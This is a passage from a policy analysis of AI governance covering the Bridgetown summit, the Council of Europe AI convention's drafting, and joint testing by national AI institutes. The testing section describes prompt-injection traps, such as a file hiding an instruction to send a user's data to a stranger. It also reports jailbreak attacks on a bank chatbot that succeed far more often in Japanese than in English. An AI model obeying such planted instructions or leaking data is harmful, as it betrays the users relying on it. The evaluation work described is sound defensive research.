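The other main result was a request from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, that UN members begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply them. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres also wanted the framework in place within a year. No government at Bridgetown committed to beginning discussions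 or to the very different goal of finishing a framework.

Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had defended this modest form in advance, describing the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, rather than a treaty or regulation. A government with few specialists might find that more useful than a binding text it cannot carry out. But the framework does not give such a government access to the models, and testing a model properly often requires the developer's help.

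Mottley asked for more than the framework offers. She agreed, in a public conversation with Guterres, that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that the Barbadian government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. The prime minister wanted this as a condition of sale. In the Paris Call, by contrast, the developer controls the shutdown mechanisms. On payment, the Paris governments recognised only a need to clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including harm across borders, and a hacked bank on a small island might not count as large-scale.

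allAfrica and Xinhua mention neither demand in their accounts of what the summit called for. Perhaps the Call to Action covers them and reporters left them out. If it doesn't, hosting gave Mottley an audience for these ideas without getting them into the result, which would be a less impressive gain than India's in Delhi. Barbados shared the organisation with the UN and could not offer anyone a trade deal.

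Hosting clearly did affect the rest of the agenda. It included the roundtable on access and language, and Guterres argued for helping countries test AI in their own languages, since models can be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety work but said that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up. The organisers had kept military uses out of the formal discussions, but Guterres, one of the co-hosts, still repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons.

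Guterres also said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That claim is too strong, for the same reason as the similar one about the 118 countries in the UN advisory body's count. But the dialogue brought in many governments that the summits and the G7 had left out. The proposed framework would go to the same wide membership, which would open the drafting to far more states than took part in any of the autumn's texts but also give the United States and China a place in talks they have so far been able to ignore. The framework will soon need a new sponsor, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

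## A treaty: the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI

Four drafts of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI are public, along with the final text, whereas the organisers of the autumn 2026 texts published none of their drafts. Readers of the Convention can therefore see which clauses changed and when, and can make a reasonable guess at who wanted the changes.

### From a feasibility study to a first draft

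In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up a preparatory committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. Member states made the committee's decisions, while non-member states, international organisations, companies and NGOs could speak, submit written proposals and join working groups. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists some of the observers, including Human Rights Watch, the International Chamber of Commerce and INRIA, a French research institute. In December 2020 the committee recommended a binding treaty rather than a non-binding text or changes to existing treaties. Respondents to a public consultation in 2021 broadly supported this, according to GPPi.

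When a new committee took over in January 2022 to negotiate the treaty, it inherited a form (binding general principles) and a subject (human rights, democracy and the rule of law) from these early steps. A government that cared more about catastrophic risks or access to computing power would have had to reopen two years of work.

On 30 June 2022, the new committee received its formal instruction to negotiate. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022), a proposal by the committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, has the same date, so most of it must have been written before the instruction.

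The Council of Europe's 46 member states could vote in the negotiations, but the eleven participating non-member states could not. These were five Latin American states (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. No African state took part, and neither did China or India. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, but the European Commission negotiated for the EU's 27 member states, which held 27 of the 46 votes. GPPi reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks in 2022, while the EU was working on its own AI Act, and that serious negotiation began only in spring 2023.

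The 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry also had no vote. An organisation without observer status needed the consent of every member state to get in, which probably kept some groups out.

### The closed drafting group

The news site Euractiv reported that the United States had asked the committee to keep observers out of the drafting group so that countries' positions would stay private. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, cites the report in *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*. Officials told GPPi that a group made up only of states would work faster and that delegates would speak more openly, since earlier leaks had complicated the talks.

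Accounts differ on how the rule came about. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the committee never formally decided on the American proposal. They said the United States, whose signature the Council of Europe wanted, pressured the secretariat into recording it as a decision. The official minutes describe it as a decision of September 2022. In either case, the full committee discussed the rule in January 2023 and kept it, so the member governments share responsibility for it.

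The closure also made it harder for observers to comment from outside the room. The drafting group's papers were confidential, so NGO representatives could not show them to colleagues or member organisations. Observers received drafts of the treaty but had little time to respond. Some repeated their written comments aloud in the full committee to make sure governments had noticed them.

The excluded organisations protested and then campaigned in public. ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law, wrote in *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) that observers had asked in January 2023 for meaningful participation, especially for groups representing marginalised people. That July, Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital rights group, published a joint statement arguing that the committee's terms of reference required it to respect existing rights and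 not reduce them to principles. GPPi agrees with the critics on one procedural point, that the closure went against terms of reference calling for meaningful participation by civil society.

Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* noted that some of the excluded groups were vocal opponents of facial recognition. The chair's first draft banned public authorities from using AI with biometric data to identify people or infer their emotions, and the January 2023 draft had no such ban. The closed group cannot have removed it, because the chair and the secretariat prepared the January draft before detailed negotiation had begun. Governments' written comments on the first draft are a more likely cause.

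The critics were not completely shut out either. Marc Rotenberg, the founder of CAIDP, took part in both the preparatory committee and the negotiating committee (Rotenberg, 2025, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). CAIDP complained about secrecy but called the treaty a milestone. GPPi credits civil society with helping to secure the article on risk and impact assessments and some language on the environment in the explanatory report.

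The rule also excluded companies, including IBM, Meta and Microsoft, but they had less to lose because several of the governments taking part already wanted the same things. GPPi found that the companies said little because they realised early on that the treaty would probably create few new duties for them. Far fewer companies attended meetings after July 2023.

### Private companies, from first draft to final text

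The clause on scope, which determines whose AI systems the treaty covers, changed more than once.

| Draft | AI used by private companies | National security and defence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Inside the scope; public bodies have some extra duties | Excludes defence; security can justify limits on some procedural rights |
| January 2023 | Inside the scope, but public bodies have a separate chapter of duties | Excludes defence |
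| July 2023 | No mention of public or private actors in the scope | No exclusion in the scope; permits restrictions that other law already allows |
| December 2023 | Three competing options | Four competing options on security; excludes defence |
| Final text, May 2024 | Each party chooses how to address the risks | Exempts security activities; excludes defence |

The first draft would have covered both the British tax authority and a British bank that used AI to decide on loans, though it gave public bodies some extra duties. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) still covered "public or private actors", but for essential services such as health and finance it relied mostly on existing law and official guidance.

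In early June 2023, the Euractiv article *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) described an American-led push to exclude private companies from the treaty. A month later, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) no longer contained the phrase covering companies, but its new scope article didn't exclude them either. An asterisk marks that article as the chair's own proposal, which the committee had not yet discussed. The new wording may have been a way to postpone the argument.

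The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (December 2023) set out three options for the convention's scope. Option A kept the general wording. Option B applied the convention to public authorities and anyone acting for them, and asked governments only to take "appropriate steps" on other companies. Option C kept the general scope but let governments deal with risks from companies "progressively". The committee's January 2024 meeting ended in stalemate. A note by the law firm Akin Gump, *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), reports that Canada, Israel, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States threatened not to sign because of the treaty's coverage of companies.

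The final text (Council of Europe, 2024) has the structure of option B and some of the wording of option C. Each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each party must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time.

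GPPi calls this an opt-in, meaning that the treaty doesn't cover companies unless a government brings them in. That slightly overstates the change, because every party has a binding duty to address risks from companies and can choose only how. But the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) accepts voluntary measures, so Britain could perhaps meet its duty for the bank by issuing guidance. Norway could not do the same because it has chosen to apply the full obligations.

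The American side mostly got what it wanted. The Commission had argued for covering companies by default and got the compulsory declaration instead. Civil society got neither of its main demands on scope. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, an open letter from dozens of organisations, asked for equal coverage of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemptions for security and defence. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly also regretted the unequal treatment of companies, according to Digital Watch, but negotiators had already finished the text when its committee reported on the treaty in April 2024 (Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*).

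This result doesn't fit well with the simple proposer model, in which a state that can only refuse to sign has no influence on the text. The United States had no vote but changed the text substantially. The most likely reason is that the other side badly wanted its signature. Many EU governments, including France and Germany, told their partners that wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. The EU also gave up little by conceding, since the AI Act would regulate companies in its market whatever the treaty required.

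British support was a factor as well as American power. Britain had a vote as a member of the Council of Europe, and it sided with the United States. The records do not show whether the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan could have won without Britain.

The concession looks less worthwhile in hindsight. The United States signed in September 2024, but GPPi considers US ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. The concession may also have helped persuade Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan to sign, but none of them has ratified either.

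### The national security exemption

If GPPi's interviews are right, the United States tried and failed to have the treaty cover national security. American negotiators argued that this would make it hard for states that abuse human rights to join, and that states that respect those rights should not use security as an excuse. The EU could not agree because its member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and had given the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty.

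Two small wording changes between December 2023 and the final text widened the exemption. Option A in the December text covered "essential" national security interests, and the final text drops "essential". Option A also exempted security activities only "if" they complied with international law and respected democratic institutions, whereas the final text exempts them "with the understanding that" they do. Under the earlier wording, a critic could have argued that a government had lost the exemption by failing to meet the condition. That argument is harder to make under the final wording, although according to the explanatory report such activities must still comply with international law. GPPi counts the surviving language as a success for civil society, which had wanted no exemption at all.

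So each of the two strongest participants won one of the main disputes and lost the other. Both times, the text moved towards the side that wanted a narrower treaty, as one would expect when negotiators need many governments to accept the result.

### Who can join, and whose consent they need

The convention is open for signature by the Council of Europe's 46 member states, the eleven non-member states that took part in the talks, and the European Union, a total of 58 possible signatories.

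The route for everyone else is much harder. GPPi describes the convention as open to any state, but Article 31 sets several conditions, and a note from the Treaty Office of the Council of Europe (2025) explains the procedure. Kenya, for example, would have to do the following:

1. Wait until the convention is in force, because the Committee of Ministers cannot invite anyone earlier.
2. Write to the Secretary General to ask for an invitation.
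3. Wait while the secretariat consults all the member states and any parties from outside the organisation.
4. Obtain the consent of every party, and a two-thirds majority in the Committee of Ministers.
5. Complete its own approval process and deposit its instrument of accession within five years of the invitation.

A single party could stop Kenya at the fourth step. The first states to ratify therefore gain a veto over later applicants as well as a say in how the treaty works. Kenya would also have to contribute to the cost of monitoring, set up or designate an independent body to oversee compliance, and report on its measures within two years. It could not reject individual articles. The only reservation the treaty permits is for federal states whose central governments lack some of the necessary powers.

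### What the Conference of the Parties can change

Once the treaty is in force, the parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, help settle disputes, hold public hearings and propose amendments. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of entry into force, so the first few parties will decide how often it meets and how much NGOs can see.

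The Conference of the Parties cannot amend the treaty by itself. If Canada ratified the treaty and later proposed a duty to report serious AI incidents, the Conference would give an opinion and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers would decide whether to approve the proposal. The amendment would then take effect only if every party accepted it. Canada could therefore block an amendment, but it could not pass one without the approval of the Committee of Ministers, where it has no seat. Azerbaijan has a seat, although it has not signed the treaty.

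Negotiators also took some power away from the Conference. The July 2023 draft let it interpret the definition of an AI system as technology changed. The final text uses the definition the OECD adopted in November 2023 and leaves the Conference only its general power to make recommendations. Uruguay therefore signed a treaty whose central definition came from the OECD, where it is not a member and has no vote.

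### Signatures and ratifications in late 2026

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe (2026)). It was the only party as of 23 October, when the Dutch Treaty Database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. Ten of the 21 signed on the day the convention opened for signature. Albania signed most recently, in June 2026.

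| Group | Could sign | Had signed | Had ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| Council of Europe members in the EU | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-member states that took part in the talks | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The EU signed the treaty on behalf of all 27 of its members, so the zero for EU countries does not mean that they oppose it. But the zero matters for entry into force, which requires five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three. If EU countries leave ratification to the EU, all three will have to come from the Council's other 19 members, such as Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine. Early drafts required six ratifications, including four by member states, so the negotiators had already lowered the threshold.

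The treaty would enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which starts with the last of these ratifications. If that ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, the waiting period would end on 10 April and the treaty would enter into force on 1 May. Until the treaty is in force, outside states cannot accede and can at most be observers. GPPi reported in November 2025 that Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and South Korea were interested in becoming observers.

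### Compared with principles and declarations

| | Principles (OECD, G7) | Summit declarations | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Members, with invited experts or partners | The host's guest list | 46 members; eleven other states and the EU; 68 non-government observers |
| Agenda | Member governments or the G7 presidency | Mainly the host | Committee of Ministers for the mandate; the chair for the first draft |
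| Drafting | Member governments, with some expert help | Mostly the host, before the meeting | States and the EU; observers could comment |
| Information | Final texts and some records of preparation | Few or no drafts | Four drafts and official minutes; closed group's papers confidential |
| Later joining | Adherence to the OECD text; Friends Group for the G7 code | Adding a signature, while the text is open | After entry into force, with every party's consent |

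The treaty does best on public access to information. The public can compare the December 2023 options with the final text and see what governments gave up, which is not possible for the Paris or Delhi summit statements. Some of the treaty's benefits are also open to states outside it. Any government may use the Council of Europe's voluntary method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, and officials and companies from 30 countries attended a training session on it in June 2025.

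The treaty does worst on later joining, at least for states that were not in the talks. A president can add a country's name to a declaration in an afternoon, but joining the treaty may take years. By then, the hardest questions, such as how to treat companies, have answers that a newcomer is unlikely to change.

A party to the convention has a seat in the Conference and a veto over amendments, whereas a member of the G7's Friends Group has no formal say over the code. This advantage mainly helps a country that joins late to block amendments that would make the treaty worse, and does little to help it get the changes it wants.

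### How far one case can be generalised

The convention shows that states without a vote can help to rewrite a treaty's most contested clause, so voting rules alone are a poor guide to influence. It also shows that a treaty's drafts can be published while the discussions that produced them stay hidden.

A single case can't show what treaties usually do, and this one is unusual in several ways. The EU was writing a binding law on the same subject at the same time, so it gave up little by conceding on the treaty's coverage of companies. One bloc held 59% of the votes. The Council of Europe also wanted to attract the United States, and might have been less flexible with a smaller country.

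The convention's records are good partly because it is a treaty and partly because of a leak. Statewatch published the first draft, which is marked "restricted". Without that leak, the public record would begin in 2023 and omit the draft's ban on some biometric uses.

The AI convention's slow start is not yet abnormal compared with that of the Council of Europe's older treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention. That treaty opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force two years and seven months later, in July 2004. In early December 2026, the AI convention had been open for two years and three months. Like the AI convention, the Budapest Convention requires the unanimous consent of its parties before a state that did not negotiate it can join. It now has about 80 parties, many of them outside Europe, which shows that such a veto can exist for decades without keeping most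 newcomers out.

But the two treaties come from the same organisation, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of using a treaty from the effects of the way the Council of Europe usually works. A binding AI treaty negotiated at the UN would be a better test, because China and India would take part in the negotiations and the EU's members would have only about a seventh of the votes.

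## Who shares test methods and results: the network of national AI institutes

The Framework Convention and the Paris Call both contain duties or promises to assess AI systems, but neither explains how to test one. Working that out internationally has largely fallen to the Network, whose ten members run tests together and publish advice. Whether a government outside the Network can rely on a member's test depends on safety compatibility, the degree to which a safety test or safeguard accepted in one country gives usable results in another.

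### From Seoul to San Diego

The US institute launched the Network in November 2024, six months after the Seoul statement of intent. Kenya joined, although it had not taken part in the leaders' session that agreed to the statement.

Neither China nor India has ever been a member, although the members arranged to meet at India's summit in February 2026. The Network's announcements list the ten members but do not explain how another state could apply, so it is unclear whether China or India could join.

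At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members made Britain the Network's coordinator and took the words "AI Safety Institutes" out of the name. In the UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, officials described this as a "re-focus" on the science of measurement. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year. Institutes that only measure AI together do not have to agree on which risks matter most, which may have made it easier for the American government to stay in the Network. The focus on measurement also gives outsiders less reason to expect warnings about dangerous models.

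### What the members have agreed

The first result under the new name was a short list of consensus points, which AISI published in February 2026. The members agreed on eight things that evaluators should do:

- decide what a test is for before designing or running it;
- describe methods openly enough for others to repeat the test;
- choose settings according to whether they want a model's best performance or its typical performance;
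- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, even on a small budget;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists;
- give estimates of uncertainty and test under realistic conditions;
- consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in them.

They left five questions open. Should every test rest on a risk model, a theory of how the thing measured could lead to harm? What should evaluators prioritise when money and time are short? What information should they share? How flexible should report templates be? And how should they test a whole AI system, such as a hospital's chatbot with its databases and filters, rather than only the model inside it?

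Few scientists would object to any of the eight points, so agreement on them shows little about the members' differences. In July the Network (NAAIMES) became more specific with its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers.

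NAAIMES recommends that testers keep the questions they use for tuning separate from those they use for the published score. A tester can often raise a model's score by rewording the questions or changing the settings, and the improvement may not carry over to new questions. With 100 questions on tax law, for example, a tester might use three to try out wordings, 72 to refine the prompt and settings, and the remaining 25 only for the published score.

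Another rule is that testers comparing models should always mark answers by the same criteria, but need not always ask the questions in the same way. A test of what each model can do at its best may need different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another.

The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), studies of whether AI helps people do harm, or how to interpret results. It also has no instructions for testing in more than one language, although the members had agreed in February that evaluators should consider this. Safeguards, agents and languages were the main subjects of the Network's joint tests in 2025, so its public advice is least complete on the subjects its members have worked on most together. The members plan to write about agents next.

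### Whose methods became the shared ones

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) claims that the February consensus reflected many of the US institute's efforts. In the same statement, NIST said that its institute takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to advocate for US interests.

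Other members describe their aims differently. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presents the guidance as drawing on the experience of all members, with Australia as one contributor. The British press release emphasizes trust and shared understanding more, though Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also promised to "lead from the front" and shape the global future of AI.

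The text of the July guidance is better evidence of influence than such statements. It refers ten times to NIST AI 800-2, the US institute's draft on automated tests, and takes its three principles for designing a test from that draft. Most of the other member institutes' documents it cites are British or Singaporean. As in the proposer model, a government that writes the first detailed text on a subject has an advantage here, even if another government coordinates the drafting. But the members may have chosen the most complete document available, and keeping some test questions back until the end does not seem to reflect a specifically American value.

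This route also gave outsiders an unusual way to influence the Network's guidance. NIST, an American agency, had published its draft for public comment, so a researcher in Brazil could have influenced the guidance by commenting on the draft, probably more easily than by approaching the Network.

Depending on one government's work is still risky because that government could change its policy. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that some experts and policymakers at a meeting in Ottawa privately doubted that the United States was a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. They were discussing American policy in general, and nothing in the guidance itself suggests bad faith.

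### Three joint tests

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three existing benchmarks. The American institute tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba.

The next two exercises were larger. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers the test of safeguards in ten languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the test of agents. Britain led the cybersecurity part of each exercise.

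| | Safeguards, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead institutes | Singapore, with Japan | Singapore |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models, one open and one closed |
| Languages | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
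| Material | 699 English prompts; over 6,000 translated prompts | 156 tasks in each language |
| Risks | Privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, attempts to bypass safeguards | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
| Scoring | One AI judge and human reviewers | Two AI judges and human reviewers |
| Average result | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | 46% and 23% of tasks passed |
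| Disagreement between AI judge and people | Over 5% in six languages; highest 18.9% | 15% to 41%, depending on judge and language |

In the February exercise, institutes translated the prompts from English, mostly by machine with corrections by native speakers. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages, and an AI judge marked whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Reviewers at the institutes then checked the marks for answers in their own languages. If a reviewer disagreed with the AI judge, the reviewer's decision counted.

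The July exercise gave agents simulated tools, such as email and banking software. Some tasks were openly criminal, and the agent passed only by refusing. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's data to a stranger. An agent also failed if it refused or could not complete a harmless request, so a 23% pass rate does not mean the agent did something dangerous in the other 77% of cases.

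The human reviewers also disagreed with one another. French and English reviewers read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to help an offender. In South Korea, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Canada's reviewer of Cantonese questioned a rule that could allow instructions for making a fake video of a public figure if they came with a warning. However, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, rather than to differences between reviewers.

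The work was unevenly divided. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each institute did in the three exercises.

| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| European Union, France, South Korea | 0 | 1 each |
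| Canada, Kenya | 0 | 0 |

The United States led only the pilot and did not take part in the agent exercise, so its influence on the Network's texts has not come from doing most of the joint testing.

Kenya's staff reviewed and analysed answers in Kiswahili in February, and their role grew in the July exercise, for which they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore, however, ran the tasks and designed the scoring. Australia, France and South Korea also contributed new parts to the July exercise without leading it, and all three ran models themselves. Adan and colleagues conclude that Kenya gained influence over the content of the test but not the means to repeat it.

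The reports are limited evidence because they may leave out some of the smaller institutes' work. Canada, a rich country, ran no models either, perhaps by choice. Access to the models was not the obstacle in February, since anyone could download both. A shortage of computing power or staff is a more likely reason, unless the institutes agreed to divide the work that way.

The division may have affected quality. In the agent exercise, the AI judges' verdicts differed from people's most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part to check the Telugu and Hindi results, and the Kenyan reviewers who could spot errors in Kiswahili did not control the judges' instructions. Poor training data in these languages could have caused the errors no matter who was in charge, but with more control the Kenyan reviewers could at least have tried to correct them.

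### A safeguard that works in English and fails in Japanese

The clearest example of poor safety compatibility comes from 251 prompts used in the February exercise to try to make a model break its instructions. In one, the model acts as a bank's chatbot that may discuss only the logged-in customer's account, and the customer asks for someone else's balance. Japan's institute compared how often such attacks succeeded in English and Japanese.

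Suppose a regulator accepts a model if no more than 30% of the attacks succeed. The 30% limit is hypothetical, but the success rates are real.

| | English | Japanese | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 26.3% | 63.7% | Passes in English, fails in Japanese |
| Model 2 | 23% | 33% | Passes in English, fails in Japanese |

The rates for Model 1 correspond to about 66 successful attacks in English and 160 in Japanese. A Japanese ministry that relied on a certificate based on English tests would have bought a chatbot that failed against most attacks in Japanese.

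The AI judge was also least reliable in Japanese, but another part of the exercise makes it less likely that marking errors caused the gap. When Japan's institute checked Model 1's answers to 400 other Japanese prompts, human reviewers found 81 answers unacceptable. The judge rejected only 41 of these, and none that the reviewers accepted, so its results gave a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. If it made the same kind of error on the attacks, it would have undercounted the failures.

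The Korean results were similar. Because the models answered differently in Korean and English, 127 attacks succeeded in only one of the two languages: 98 in Korean and 29 in English. Some failures in Farsi were subtle. One model was asked about a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns. Its English answer advised avoiding the neighbour and reporting the matter, while its Farsi answer recommended talking to the neighbour directly, and the AI judge accepted both.

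On privacy, however, the two models did about 8 and 14 percentage points worse in English than in the language where each did best. A country therefore cannot estimate the score in its own language by subtracting a fixed amount from the English score.

### Who receives what

Governments can share five kinds of information about AI testing, and each reaches a different audience.

| Information | Public | Members of the Network | Private agreements |
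|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Consensus points, guidance, reports on joint tests | Drafts and technical discussions | Methods for sensitive tests |
| Tools | Testing software and many prompts | Help with using them; some restricted test sets | Test sets on weapons or cyberattacks |
| Results | Joint results, without matching scores to named models | Which model got which score | Detailed findings on a developer's model |
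| Model access | Open models and paid services | No general right to unreleased models | Unreleased models, for selected governments |
| Incident reports | Whatever companies or governments publish | No published procedure | Whatever the parties agree |

Methods and tools are the easiest to publish, because they become more valuable when others use them. The two main software packages for running the tests, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, are free. The prompts from the February exercise are on the Moonshot website.

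The institutes publish test results without showing which model earned which score. The February report names Mistral Large and Gemma 2 as the models tested, but not which was Model A, and the agent report does not name its models. A health ministry in Indonesia therefore cannot use the scores to decide which model to buy. Withholding this information is still reasonable for a study of methods, and developers may cooperate more readily if nobody ranks them.

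Access to unreleased models is the most restricted of the five. After their 2024 agreement on joint testing, the British and American institutes both tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Kenya and Canada did not gain the same access by joining the Network. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, notes that the British and American institutes are unusual because frontier companies are based in their countries. She argues that they should share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

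*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) discusses cryptographic and hardware methods that could protect both a developer's model and an evaluator's test. If these methods became practical, a developer would have less reason to give only one or two trusted governments access to its model.

The Network has no published procedure for incident reports, and the relevant promises in the Paris Call leave the question of how to share them to later talks.

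The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) gives the fullest argument about where to draw these lines. It starts from the principle that evaluators should publish as much as possible, because others cannot trust, compare or correct results without knowing how the evaluator got them. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest.

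The Canadian institute makes three exceptions. Questions about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks may contain dangerous knowledge. Successful methods for getting round a model's safeguards would give criminals instructions. And if test questions become public, developers may train new models on them, intentionally or not, and the scores will become much less informative. In each case, the evaluator can still describe how it built and checked the test.

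It then distinguishes three audiences: the public, who should get enough to understand the results; trusted bodies such as governments, which may get sensitive details; and developers, who may need to know exactly how their model failed. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes a similar three-level scheme for biological risks.

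The exceptions are sensible, but the second audience raises the question of who belongs to it. The Canadian institute names the Network's members as suitable to receive dangerous findings and to hold secret test questions. Brazil's government could also qualify as a trusted body, but someone would have to decide that it did, and there is no procedure for asking. A rule written to keep information from criminals could therefore keep it from most governments too. One remedy would be to base access on security and need rather than on membership. A Brazilian agency with a secure laboratory could then receive a test that a Network member without one could not.

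### When a result is usable in another country

Testers can compare shared results only if they tested the same thing, which is hard to ensure. Companies that host the same model can run it with different settings or in a compressed form, and NAAIMES warns that its abilities may differ materially as a result. Tests in Nairobi and London may therefore give different scores even if both reports name the same model.

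The questions also have to mean the same thing in both places, and an accurate translation does not ensure this when the laws differ. One prompt in the February exercise concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewer pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so helping someone copy the poem was no longer a violation there. The same answer could still be a failure in a country with longer protection.

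Chance also affects test results. In the cybersecurity part of the agent exercise, the institutes gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 tasks. One model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of the tasks, and the other did so on 57%. Two countries that ran each task only once could easily get different results. The Canadian institute gives the simpler example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score is 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

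The institutes also varied the agents' instructions and removed individual tools, but neither change clearly affected success. Higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success but not the other's. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Countries that want comparable results should therefore agree first on the tasks, the number of attempts and the marking, and worry less about wording the instructions identically.

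Governments may disagree about what counts as safe even if test scores are comparable, and the Network has not set passing scores. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for tests that others can reproduce and that are valid outside the laboratory, while American guidance is voluntary.

China's approach differs more. Its 2024 technical standard on security requirements for generative AI services requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable and a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list that it should not answer. The risks covered by the standard include content that conflicts with "core socialist values". In the Network's February exercise, by contrast, an answer could be acceptable without being a refusal, and reviewers valued refusals that gave a reason or offered a lawful alternative. The American institute has also tested for political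 content. In its 2025 evaluation of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the institute measured how often they repeated what it called Chinese Communist Party narratives.

A Chinese certificate and a Network member's test would thus be hard to exchange as a whole, but some parts could match. Neither side wants a model to help with bank fraud or cyberattacks, so both could run the same tasks on those subjects and compare scores without agreeing about politics. Because China is not a member, the Network's joint exercises have not included such a comparison. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia that buys models from both China and a Network member has to make the comparison itself.

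### What outsiders can do with the guidance

The Network wrote its guidance partly for governments and businesses outside its membership, and they can use it without permission. An Indonesian university could download an open model and Moonshot, choose a public benchmark, withhold some questions and publish a respectable result. The translation and marking rules in the February report would also help it, in some ways more than the July guidance.

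The guidance assumes that evaluators will use existing tests, but many languages have few good ones, and it does not explain how to build more. It also suggests repeated trials and human checks of the AI judge, which cost money, without indicating which steps an evaluator with little money should skip. France's institute has since offered a partial answer. As AISI summarises it, evaluators should start from the decision that the test has to inform, run a cheap test first, and go further only if it shows signs of a problem. A health ministry buying a chatbot, for example, might try a hundred questions in the local language before paying for any expensive study.

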